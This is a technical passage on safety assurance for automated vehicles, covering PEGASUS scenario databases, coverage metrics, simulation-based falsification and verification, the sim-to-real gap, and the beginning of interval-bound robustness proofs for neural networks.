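PEGASUS had 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Volkswagen and Bosch, and a budget of €34.5 million. Its example system was a "highway chauffeur", which drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes and brakes in emergencies. A human driver takes over on request. The system's operating limits excluded construction sites, motorway entrances and exits, and extreme weather.

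Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, explains why the partners couldn't show that the system was safe just by driving it. On German motorways, one fatal accident occurred about every 614 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that the system halves this risk, testers would have to drive 6.14 billion kilometres with no more than one fatal accident. A hundred cars travelling at 100 km/h day and night would need 70 years to cover that distance.

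PEGASUS proposed instead to test the situations in which a crash could happen and to skip most of the uneventful driving in between.

### One cut-in from the road to the safety argument

Suppose a measurement car is driving at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when a car at 80 km/h pulls out 15 metres ahead of it. PEGASUS collected such events in a database, along with accident data and results from driving simulators. Zlocki (2019) describes how operators convert each recording to a common format before the database turns it into scenarios. Software calculates quantities such as the time to collision (1.8 seconds in this example) and assigns the event to a type, here "cut-in".

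To fill gaps in the recordings, PEGASUS researchers also worked out types of scenario by reasoning about where another vehicle could start and which side of the test vehicle would be hit if nobody reacted. In one type of cut-in, for example, the other car starts ahead in the next lane and the collision would be at the front of the test vehicle.

The library describes the cut-in at three levels. The functional scenario is a sentence: "On a three-lane motorway in rain, a slower car moves into the test vehicle's lane." The logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and the concrete scenario gives it one value. PEGASUS arranged the parameters in six layers. For the cut-in, they might look like this:

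| Layer | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Lanes 3–4 m wide | 3.5 m |
| 2. Signs and barriers | Speed limit 100–130 km/h | 120 km/h |
| 3. Temporary changes | None | None |
| 4. Moving objects | Test vehicle at 80–130 km/h; other car at 60–120 km/h; gap of 5–60 m | 110 km/h; 80 km/h; 15 m |
| 5. Environment | Rain of 0.1–10 mm/h; 10–40 °C | 2 mm/h; 20 °C |
| 6. Digital information | Detailed map available or missing | Available |

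Engineers then add pass criteria and vary the parameters. Suppose the brakes take hold after 0.5 seconds and slow the test vehicle at 5 m/s², as on the shuttle, while the other car keeps its speed. If the difference in speed is Δv metres per second, the test vehicle avoids a collision when the gap in metres is larger than

0.5 × Δv + Δv² / 10

In the concrete scenario, Δv is 8.3 and the vehicle needs 11.1 metres, so it avoids the car with almost four metres to spare. If its perception recognises the cut-in half a second later, it needs 15.3 metres and hits the car.

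PEGASUS divided testing between simulation, a test track and public roads. In simulation, software automatically varied the parameters of all logical scenarios, searching for collisions and the boundary between safe and unsafe values. On the track, engineers ran selected scenarios, including cut-ins on three lanes, with automated cars and a soft dummy vehicle, and compared the results with the simulation. On public roads, testers could not arrange a cut-in, so the test plan specified only conditions such as the route, weather and time of day. They looked for unexpected situations, added them to the database and replayed them in simulation.

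PEGASUS rated each run in four stages and combined the results. In one of Steininger's examples, a run fails the first two stages and passes the last two, but still passes overall. An assessor should therefore ask for the result of each stage.

The ratings go into a safety argument that links the project's top-level goals to its methods and the evidence they produced. Steininger writes that nobody can provide valid statistical proof of the expected safety before the system is on the market, so developers must keep monitoring it afterwards.

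### Why a recording is a poor test

The other driver in the recorded cut-in pulled out because the measurement car had left a certain gap. Replaying the recording to every new version of the software would be simpler, but a more cautious version would leave a larger gap, and the other car's recorded positions would no longer make sense.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give a similar example in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*. One version of a system changes lanes into a narrow gap and comes too close to another car, so the test reveals a fault. A second version keeps larger distances and never starts the lane change, so the same test is almost worthless. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to testing at random. Developers can reuse the logical scenario, but they need to search its parameter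 ranges again for the values that are hardest for the current version.

### From motorways to cities

PEGASUS dealt with vehicles moving in the same direction between barriers, whereas the shuttle's district has crossings, parked vans and children. VVM (Verification and Validation Methods), a successor project, extended the approach to urban driving. Galbas (2020), in *Next development step for safety assessment of L4/5 vehicles within PEGASUS-Family*, presents criticality analysis as a core element of the project's safety argument. Analysts look for circumstances that make traffic dangerous, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian, and study what makes them dangerous. A library organised around such causes is easier to defend than a list of manoeuvres. In the data flow shown by Mosebach (2022), this analysis comes before engineers query the database and choose concrete scenarios.

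ISO has standardised parts of the approach. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary. According to a comparison of terms by the European project Hi-Drive, it adds an "abstract" scenario, which describes the situation in a formal language, between the functional and logical levels. ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a process for evaluating safety with scenarios and groups critical scenarios by whether they arise from other traffic, perception or vehicle control. The cut-in is a traffic scenario. Spray that hides the other car would make it a perception scenario, and a slippery road would make it a vehicle-control scenario. For the shuttle's developers, this is an improvement on PEGASUS because perception has its own category.

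No company records everything, so organisations also began to share scenarios. The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI launched the Safety Pool database in 2021 so that organisations could exchange scenarios and search for those that fit an ODD. The EU's SUNRISE project aimed to connect existing databases. According to the transport partnership ERTICO, it ran from September 2022 to August 2025 with a budget of €13.5 million.

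SUNRISE produced a safety assurance framework made up of a method, a toolchain and a data framework, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. The data framework is an online platform where users can extract scenarios from external databases, allocate them to test environments and manage the results. CCAM Partnership's *How the SUNRISE Interactive Handbook helps experts make CCAM safer* adds that the project tried parts of the safety assurance framework on several use cases. Under a 2026 EU research funding call listed by CORDIS, the data framework is expected to link various scenario databases.

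Connecting databases makes more scenarios available but harder to count. One database might call any lane change within 50 metres a cut-in, while another requires a time to collision below four seconds. Two databases might also include the same accident, so adding up their entries would count it twice.

### What coverage divides by

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, note that a proposed framework for approving automated vehicles requires test scenarios to cover the ODD adequately. An assessor needs a measure of coverage to judge whether it is adequate, and the result depends largely on the total used as the measure's denominator.

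| Measure | What it divides by | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | All listed values of all attributes | Failures that need two conditions at once |
| Parameter space | Cells into which engineers divide the ranges of a logical scenario | Failures in one corner of a cell |
| Combinations of t factors | All combinations of values for any t factors | Failures that need t + 1 conditions |
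| Recorded driving | Hours or encounters in the recordings | Situations nobody recorded |
| Graph patterns | Road users in a set of scenes | Features that the graph leaves out |
| Learned labels | Types of conflict in a taxonomy | Types that the software labelled wrongly |

The first measure is easy to satisfy. The shuttle's ODD has ten attributes with four permitted bands each, for a total of 40 bands. Each test covers one band per attribute, so four tests can cover all 40. In a poster, Buermann, de Gelder and Op den Camp distinguish between how well the driving data cover the ODD and how well the selected test scenarios do. Good data don't help if the developer selects only easy scenarios from them.

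Parameter coverage depends on how finely engineers divide the ranges. If they divide three parameters of the cut-in into ten bands each, one test in each of the resulting 1,000 cells gives 100% coverage. If an assessor halves the width of every band, there are 8,000 cells and the same tests cover 12.5%. The coarse division is adequate only if the vehicle behaves the same way throughout each cell. Software testers call such a cell an equivalence class, and the industry white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* by Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) discusses equivalence classes together with scenario-based testing. The assumption is reasonable for braking distances, which change smoothly with speed, but less so for a neural network that may detect a pedestrian at 20 metres and miss her at 21.

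A developer who measures coverage as a share of recorded driving might report that the library's scenarios account for 99.5% of the shuttle's 200 recorded hours. Someone should watch the remaining hour, which fits no scenario.

Developers can also measure coverage by counting behaviours. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, point out that an ODD defines where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They combine the PEGASUS layers with an illustrative list of 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes, to generate families of scenarios. Only one behaviour, "Crosswalk / VRU Avoidance", is named for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, so the shuttle's developer would have to divide it much further.

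### Pairs, triples and the limits of combination

Steininger's example of a logical scenario, a car approaching a traffic jam on a curve, also has ten parameters. If each takes four values, there are 1,048,576 combinations, as many as the shuttle's ODD had before exclusions. Testers can cover all pairs of values with far fewer tests. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these, so testers need at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

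| Factors combined | Combinations of values | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Ten factors require more tests than the lower bound of 16. With exactly 16 tests, each pair of values from different factors would have to occur exactly once, so no two tests could share more than one value. But each of the ten values in a test would have to recur in three other tests, which would require 30 other tests when there are only 15.

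Covering every pair still takes far fewer tests than covering every combination, and this is justified if failures come from one or two conditions. But suppose the shuttle's detector fails only when low sun, a wet road and a grey coat coincide. A suite of 30 tests that covers every pair includes at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of the 7,680 triples, or 47%, and could easily leave out this one. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that coverage arguments usually consider factors one at a time or combine at most two or three.

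### Coverage from graphs and learned labels

Mühlenstädt and Bause represented each traffic scene as a graph. Every road user is a node, and each connection records whether one road user follows, leads, drives beside or faces another. They defined 18 patterns, such as a cut-in at an intersection, and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse 2.0 dataset and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. Overall, the patterns covered 62% of the nodes.

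The comparison of the two sets is more useful than the total. A cut-out, in which a vehicle leaves the lane and exposes what was ahead of it, occurred at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes but 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in simulation, at 42.3% against 31.8%. A developer could use these figures to decide which scenarios to add. However, the simulated figures depend on the traffic that the researchers' script generated, and other CARLA users could produce a different mix. The paper also reports large gaps for combinations such as "following and overtaking", but overtaking isn't among its 18 patterns, so those figures are hard to interpret.

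Because nobody can define every pattern by hand, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of 192 numbers, with similar scenes close together. Testers can then look for regions that contain real scenes but no simulated ones. The network receives each road user's type, speed and relation to the others, so it would not distinguish a pedestrian in black at night from one in yellow at noon if they moved in the same way.

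Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a model called *SCOUT* to recognise which types of conflict a recording contains. They used 90,000 scenes from vehicles operated by the company Nuro and 68 types of conflict from a study of human drivers. They labelled 10,000 scenes with a mostly automated tool and used most of these to adapt a large vision-language model, which labelled the other 80,000. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, on the large model's labels.

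SCOUT needs 7.3 seconds per scene, while a person needs 10 to 15 minutes. The whole collection would take about 180 hours of computing instead of some 19,000 hours of human work. On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. These scores mainly measure agreement between machines, because most of the reference labels, which Yildiz and colleagues call human, came from the automated tool.

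Such labels are least reliable for rare conflicts. If a type of conflict never occurred in the 90,000 scenes and the software wrongly reported it in 0.1% of them, the developer would find 90 apparent examples and count the type as covered. SCOUT also relies on features computed by the vehicle's own perception software, so it has little chance of detecting a conflict with a pedestrian that the software missed. An assessor should have people check a sample for every rare type, starting with those that have only a few examples.

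### How long it takes to meet every class

All these measures require a list of classes, and developers want to know when they have recorded enough traffic to complete it. Hauer and colleagues treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of picture cards someone needs to buy to get the full set.

Suppose traffic consists of 100 equally likely classes of scenario. The first encounter always adds a new class. Once 99 are known, only one encounter in 100 adds the last, so it takes 100 encounters on average. The average for the whole set is

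100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/1 ≈ 519 encounters

Real classes are far from equally likely. If one of the 100 occurs once in 10,000 encounters and the others share the rest equally, the average rises to just over 10,000. For any probabilities p₁ to p_N, Hauer and colleagues use

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_N x))] dx

Each factor in round brackets is the chance that a given class has appeared by point x, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one class is still missing.

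To decide when to stop recording, they add an imaginary undiscovered class with probability p_new and simulate how many encounters give the developer a 95% or 99% chance of seeing every class, including this one. If the developer has recorded more than that and nothing new has appeared, recording can stop. They tried this on four sets of class frequencies, three of them invented. One set represents 50,000 recorded motorway scenarios of 45 types. If a new type occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, the 99% requirement is 46,561 scenarios, so the recordings are sufficient. If it occurs once in 100,000, the requirement rises to 512,982 and the developer must continue recording.

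The number of known types hardly affected the results, because the rarest type takes so long to appear that the others appear first. The calculation therefore depends mainly on p_new, which Hauer and colleagues admit is difficult to choose. Even a one-in-10,000 situation would occur about every 20 days for a shuttle with 500 encounters a day.

### Coverage of an unknown whole

The main objection to coverage figures is that they are relative to a library, and nobody knows how complete it is. Suppose the shuttle's developer has tested all 100 classes in the library and reports 100% coverage. An engineer then thinks of skateboarders and adds a class for them, which reduces coverage to 99%. The shuttle is as safe as before, and the developer now knows of a class it hasn't tested. A developer who is paid or approved according to the percentage has a reason not to look for new classes.

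One reply is to use the number of classes seen only once to estimate the share of traffic that belongs to classes not yet seen. Suppose traffic includes 1,000 unusual classes, each occurring once in 100,000 encounters. Together they make up 1% of traffic. After 50,000 encounters, the developer will have met about 393 of them, about 303 exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of classes seen once by the number of encounters, which gives 303 / 50,000, or about 0.6%. This matches the share of traffic made up by the 607 classes still missing, and the developer can calculate it without knowing how many classes exist.

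Developers can also plot the number of classes found against the number of encounters and see whether the curve flattens. In this example, the first 10,000 encounters add about 95 unusual classes and the fifth 10,000 add about 64, so the list is unfinished. But the curve can also flatten because the classes are broad. If the only class were "pedestrian crosses the road", it would flatten almost immediately.

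A third answer is to weight each class by exposure, meaning how often the vehicle meets it. If 10 of 100 classes are untested but account for 0.2% of encounters, coverage is 90% by count and 99.8% by exposure. The exposure figure is closer to what a passenger will experience, but it can mislead if the rare classes are the dangerous ones. If those 10 classes cause half of all serious injuries, the tests cover only half of the harm, so an assessor should also ask for a figure weighted by injuries.

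The replies improve on a bare percentage, but they all depend on where and when the data was recorded. Hauer and colleagues warn that recording in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains. Similarly, a curve for the shuttle's district can flatten over a dry summer and rise again when leaves start to fall. The estimates also assume independent samples, as the tests on labelled pedestrians do.

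### What the layers leave out

The PEGASUS layers describe traffic well. They cover positions, speeds and lane widths, which engineers can measure and which determine whether a collision is physically avoidable. But like the attributes of an ODD, the layers leave out much of what makes a pedestrian hard to see, such as a grey coat against a grey wall.

Even where the layers include something visual, they often describe it simply. In a framework developed for PEGASUS, a vehicle is hidden if another blocks the straight line between it and the test vehicle on a plan of the road, whatever sensors the test vehicle has. Steininger's traffic jam example specifies rain with droplets of 20 to 100 micrometres. Droplets that small normally occur in fog or fine drizzle, since most raindrops are at least half a millimetre wide. The difference would change a simulated camera image considerably, though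 it hardly affects a braking calculation.

The estimates of missing classes have the same weakness. If the shuttle's classes describe only movement, the developer may see no new classes for months and estimate that almost none are missing, even though the detector could still fail to distinguish a coat from the wall.

Engineers can add appearance to the catalogue, for example as four levels of contrast between a person and the background. This would quadruple the number of full combinations, but the lower bound for covering every pair of values would stay at 16 scenarios. Choosing the right factors is harder, because they depend on the detector. A new version of the network may detect people in grey coats but miss people with umbrellas, which the catalogue doesn't list.

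## Using a simulator to define and test perception

A scenario library entry, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, has no image for the detector to process. Engineers can produce one with a simulator by setting the van's position, the pedestrian's clothes and the time of day. If they can list all the permitted settings, they have a formal description of a whole set of images, which a collection of photographs can't provide.

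### Letting the simulator define a pedestrian

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use this description as a specification. They start from the statement that engineers would like to prove about a detector f, where ∀ means "for every" and Φ is the required property:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Nobody can replace either question mark, because that requires knowing which images contain pedestrians and where, which is the problem the detector is supposed to solve.

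A simulator is a function g that turns a list of parameters s into an image g(s). Engineers can describe the set S of permitted parameters, and each s includes the pedestrians' positions. The statement becomes

∀s ∈ S, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

For the shuttle, Φ could require the detector to report a person within a metre of the true position whenever s includes a pedestrian within 24 metres. This requirement covers every image the simulator can make, including those nobody has rendered.

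The drawback is that a pedestrian is now defined as whatever the simulator renders as one. If its designers never modelled a wheelchair, the specification excludes wheelchair users, just as the rule about two arms and two legs did. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the digital twins (virtual copies) of two real sites with roadside lidar contained no walking pedestrians. In such a twin, even a detector that is switched off meets the requirement "the detector finds every walking pedestrian", because there are none to find.

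Girard-Satabin and colleagues also split the driving software into perception p and reasoning r. Perception should recover the relevant parameters with an error of at most ε:

∀s ∈ S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

As with a perception contract, the reasoning part must then be safe for any error up to ε. A developer could prove p once and repeat only the proof of r for a country with different traffic rules.

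An image of a van can be identical whether a person is completely hidden behind it or the pavement there is empty, so p must give the same output in both cases and will be wrong in one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that different parameters may share an image once some error is allowed, but this works only if those parameters differ by no more than 2ε. The shuttle's engineers would have to exempt hidden people from Φ and decide how much of a person must be visible, just as they did in the labelling guide.

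### Proofs for images of 49 pixels

The 2019 preprint contained no results. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues added some in the version for the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Their images were tiny black-and-white grids in which each white pixel was an obstacle. A small neural network had to output "change direction" whenever an obstacle was in the bottom half. They translated the trained network into a logical formula and had four solvers, programs that reason about such formulas, look for an obstacle that the network would miss. Two of them managed to prove that there was none:

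| Image size | Solver z3 | Solver CVC4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 × 5 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s |
| 7 × 7 | 434 s | No answer within an hour |

At the two larger sizes, training and testing together used only a minority of the possible images, so the proofs covered many new ones. But by the paper's count, only 19,650 images are possible at 7 × 7, and a computer could have run such a small network on all of them in less than 434 seconds. The experiment shows that the method works in principle, but it doesn't show that the method saves effort.

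Going from 9 to 49 pixels multiplied z3's running time by about 11,000, and a 1,000 by 600 camera image has 600,000 pixels. Proving such properties of neural networks is NP-hard, so every known method has enormous running times in the worst cases. The solver also needs a logical description of the simulator. For the toy problem, that description only had to state that every pixel is black or white. For a realistic street, it would have to include how the simulator calculates shadows, reflections and rain, which the paper leaves for later work. The project's web page, *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists proofs for the same three sizes and describes larger images as "in progress".

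### Searching for a counterexample

A single missed pedestrian is enough to disprove the statement about all s in S, and engineers can find one by running the simulator without translating it into logic. This is falsification, an automated search for a case that violates a stated property. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, presented a toolkit for it, which works in a loop:

1. A sampler chooses parameters s, either from given ranges or from a Scenic program.
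2. A simulator runs the vehicle's software under those conditions.
3. A monitor calculates the robustness value ρ, which is negative if the run violates the property.
4. The toolkit stores s and ρ in a table, and the sampler can use the scores to choose the next s.

If the shuttle's ρ falls as the sun gets lower, the sampler tries an even lower sun. This works well when the shuttle's behaviour deteriorates gradually. But if the detector misses only people with umbrellas, ρ may not fall until the sampler happens to pick an umbrella.

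*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In the tests, which ran for 30 seconds each in the flight simulator X-Plane, the aircraft started up to eight metres from the centreline. It had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and had to stay there for the rest of the run. The researchers varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

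Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, every run succeeded, so the network's errors caused all the failures.

The table of runs helped to explain the failures. TaxiNet veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses it and the markings disappear. It also did badly in the dim early morning and, more surprisingly, on bright, cloudless afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the image shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in X-Plane, which would be impossible at a real airport, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

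They then retrained the network on the same number of images, chosen in three different ways:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Samples spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra samples from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers trained the network in the second row further with 20% more images. It met the requirement in 85% of runs when the extra images were general, but in 73% when they showed the intersection. A developer who adds umbrellas to the shuttle's training set should therefore repeat all the tests, including those without umbrellas.

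A flight simulator's settings can also be misleading. Fremont and colleagues used no rain settings between zero and 25% because X-Plane seemed to show rain only at about 25% and above. A tester who set the rain to 10% would have tested on a dry runway but recorded the result as a pass in light rain.

As with an over-sampled test set, the share of failures in a guided search doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road. If no runs fail, the sampler may have missed the conditions that cause failures. To estimate the rate, engineers have to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

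### From a simulated failure rate to a real one

Suppose the shuttle's engineers do this and the detector misses one simulated pedestrian in a million. Let Q be the distribution of simulated images, P the distribution of real images from the shuttle's cameras, and A the set of images in which the detector misses a pedestrian. The simulated miss rate is Q(A) and the real one is P(A).

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of images:

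TV(P, Q) = max over all sets B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

Since A is one of these sets,

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.01 and the simulated miss rate is one in a million, the real miss rate could be as high as 1.0001%. Lowering the simulated rate to one in a billion would leave this bound almost unchanged. The simulated rate is informative only if the distance is about as small as the rate.

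For camera images, the total variation distance (TV) is probably close to its maximum of 1. A program that classifies images as real or simulated, given equal numbers of each, can be right at most (1 + TV) / 2 of the time. So if a program is right 99% of the time, the distance is at least 0.98, and the bound does not rule out the detector missing 98% of real pedestrians. The detector may do better than this worst case, because the program may be recognising the texture of the asphalt, which may make no difference to the detector.

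Engineers can get a more useful bound by considering only failures. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) adds a gap α to the simulated failure rate, where α is the most that the real rate is assumed to exceed the simulated one. Engineers then have to justify α, for example by running the same trials in simulation and in reality and comparing the outcomes. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that for one such method, SureSim, the best simulator has results that differ from reality by a constant amount, so a simulator that is always too pessimistic by the same margin is more useful than one that is right on average but whose errors vary.

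For the shuttle, the real miss rate can't exceed the simulated miss rate plus the share of pairs in which the detector finds the simulated pedestrian but misses the real one. Showing that this share is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 representative pairs with no such case. A test with no simulator would need the same number of real pedestrians, so although simulation makes failures easier to find, this argument doesn't make it easier to show that they are rare.

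### From simulation to the test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* reports an early attempt to check simulated results against a real car. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The researchers built a digital twin of a Californian test track and ran 1,294 simulated tests with VerifAI. The car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of them. The researchers then repeated seven of the cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs.

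| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) | 1 |

The simulator was useful for choosing tests. This matters because setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took the rest of the day. But the percentages are very uncertain. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones.

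The most worrying run was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track. The simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, measured from the car's centre, while the real car came within 1.94 metres. Two other track runs of the same case were safe. The researchers concluded that their simulation was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

The study also provides little evidence about perception. The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and one to perception. In the perception failure, the software didn't detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. The software detected obstacles with lidar, so the result doesn't show whether a simulated pedestrian is realistic enough to test a camera-based detector.

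### Detectors on real and simulated images

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false confidence, where a simulator is too easy and hides real failures, from false alarms, where a simulator produces failures that don't occur on the road. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one of four types of measurement: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how similar two images look can't show whether the vehicle would brake in both.

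*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) compares detectors on real driving images and on reconstructions of the same scenes. On the reconstructions, the detectors reached 47.5–57.6% of their mean average precision on the real images. If the shuttle's detector lost as much, a score of 0.80 on real images would fall to between 0.38 and 0.46. Most of the extra errors would not occur on real images, and engineers could waste months fixing them. Despite the lower average, some pedestrians may be easier to find in the reconstruction, so engineers could also overestimate how well the detector finds them on the road.

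*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also found that simulated camera input matched real input poorly, and that this mismatch contributed to driving failures. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements, reduced the mismatch. The obstacles in the perception tests were only about 40 to 120 centimetres away, so the size of the effect may be different on a street.

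A system may produce the same output from both images for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, give the example of a model that chooses the same steering angle twice, once from the lane boundaries and once from spurious patterns in the sky. To detect this, they search for a small change to each image that shifts the model's output by a set amount, then compare which parts of the two images had to change.

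Researchers tested one steering model and two models for road markings and road area on 96 real scenes, each with synthetic versions from ten image generators. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15%), the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and for matching the real image's output, but the model relied on noticeably different parts of the two images. Across 60 further pairs, agreement between outputs barely correlated with agreement between the parts used. The 15% depends on how the researchers defined high and low ranks, and a second method of identifying the parts used often ranked the generators differently. None of the models was built to detect pedestrians, but a shuttle detector that recognises simulated people by their unnaturally sharp outlines would pass every simulated test and could fail in fog.

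### Reconstructed and generated worlds

Developers have tried to reduce these differences by building simulators from recordings. In Gaussian splatting, software represents a recorded street as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the photographs. It can then draw the street from new camera positions. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) used this technique to rerun a complete driving system on 50 recorded clips of following and cut-in manoeuvres, and measured how far the vehicle drifted from its original path. Its authors concluded that they no longer had to bypass the perception software in simulation. This is the developers' own evaluation, and a small drift while following a car wouldn't show that the system can detect a pedestrian. A recording also contains nothing that the camera couldn't see, so someone still has to add anything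 that was hidden, such as a person behind a van.

Other generators learn to draw the scene. Some translate a simulator's picture into a more realistic one. *BodyBridge* (2026), which deals with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, notes that the untranslated picture has the exact body pose but looks very different from real photographs. Translation can make a pedestrian look more real, but if it also turns her away from the road, the planner may predict that she will stay on the pavement, while the label still records that she is facing the road.

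The learned world models that developers announced in 2025 and 2026 generate how a scene continues, including how it responds to the vehicle's actions. They can produce rare situations with realistic light and texture. But a model that generates each image from the previous ones may leave out a pedestrian after she walks behind a van. The street then looks realistic but empty, and nothing in the video shows that she is missing. A conventional simulator stores her position, so she comes out on the other side.

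This undermines the CAMUS argument. Its statement about all s in S makes sense because the simulator reliably draws what s describes. If g is a neural network, engineers need evidence that it draws a pedestrian whenever s contains one, and their specification for this is no more complete than the one they have for the detector. In a screening test by Safaei and colleagues, three of ten generators produced failed scenes in all 36 of their images. A developer who chose a generator solely by its score for agreement on which area was road would have picked one of these three. It scored 0.58 out of 1, the highest of the ten, while the generator whose images were closest to the intended ones scored 0.38.

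Errors in the generator can make the detector look worse or better than it is. If the generator fails to draw one pedestrian in a thousand, a perfect detector appears to miss 0.1% of people, and engineers can find the mistake by looking at the misses. If the generator draws people in dark coats more clearly than a real camera would, the detector passes and nobody has a reason to look at the images.

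An assessor should therefore ask for people to compare a random sample of generated images, including ones on which the detector succeeded, with the parameters used to generate them. Using a second detector for this check would be much cheaper, but that detector could share the tested detector's blind spots, especially if both were trained on the same driving logs. Human checkers would need as large a sample as an audit of labels requires, and they could confirm only that the images look right to people.

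## Proving robustness around labelled images

Nobody can yet prove a property for every image that a realistic simulator can draw, so most researchers who verify neural networks work from one labelled photograph at a time. They prove that small changes to its pixels can't change the network's answer, a property called local robustness.

### Why researchers chose this property

Suppose a network gives an image x a score Fᵢ(x) for each class i and reports the class with the highest score. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, define robustness as follows. If x has the label i, the network is ε-robust at x when

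Fᵢ(x′) − Fⱼ(x′) > 0 for every other class j and every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε

The maximum norm ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the norm ball around x contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.01.

Interest in robustness grew after researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier fail. Engineers can search for such changes, but Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) warn in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that a search may miss some, making the network look safer than it is. A proof of robustness rules out missed changes.

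The robustness property is easy to state. An engineer supplies a photograph, a label and a value for ε, and doesn't have to describe what a pedestrian looks like. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) shows that the property fits the usual form of a formal specification, with a set of admissible inputs, a limit on their distance from the original, and a condition on the output. A developer with 100,000 labelled images can use a short script to generate a specification for each one.

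### A proof for two neurons

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Both have a brightness of 0.5, and the label is "pedestrian". The network has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The pedestrian score minus the background score is m = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, so the network outputs "pedestrian" when m is positive.

With ε = 0.1, each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest method of proof, interval bounds, calculates a range for each step of the network:

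1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. The neurons replace negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. m therefore lies between 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.3.

The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails even though the network is robust. Step 3 allows both neurons to reach 0.2 at once, which is impossible because h₁ is positive only when the first pixel is brighter and h₂ only when the second is.

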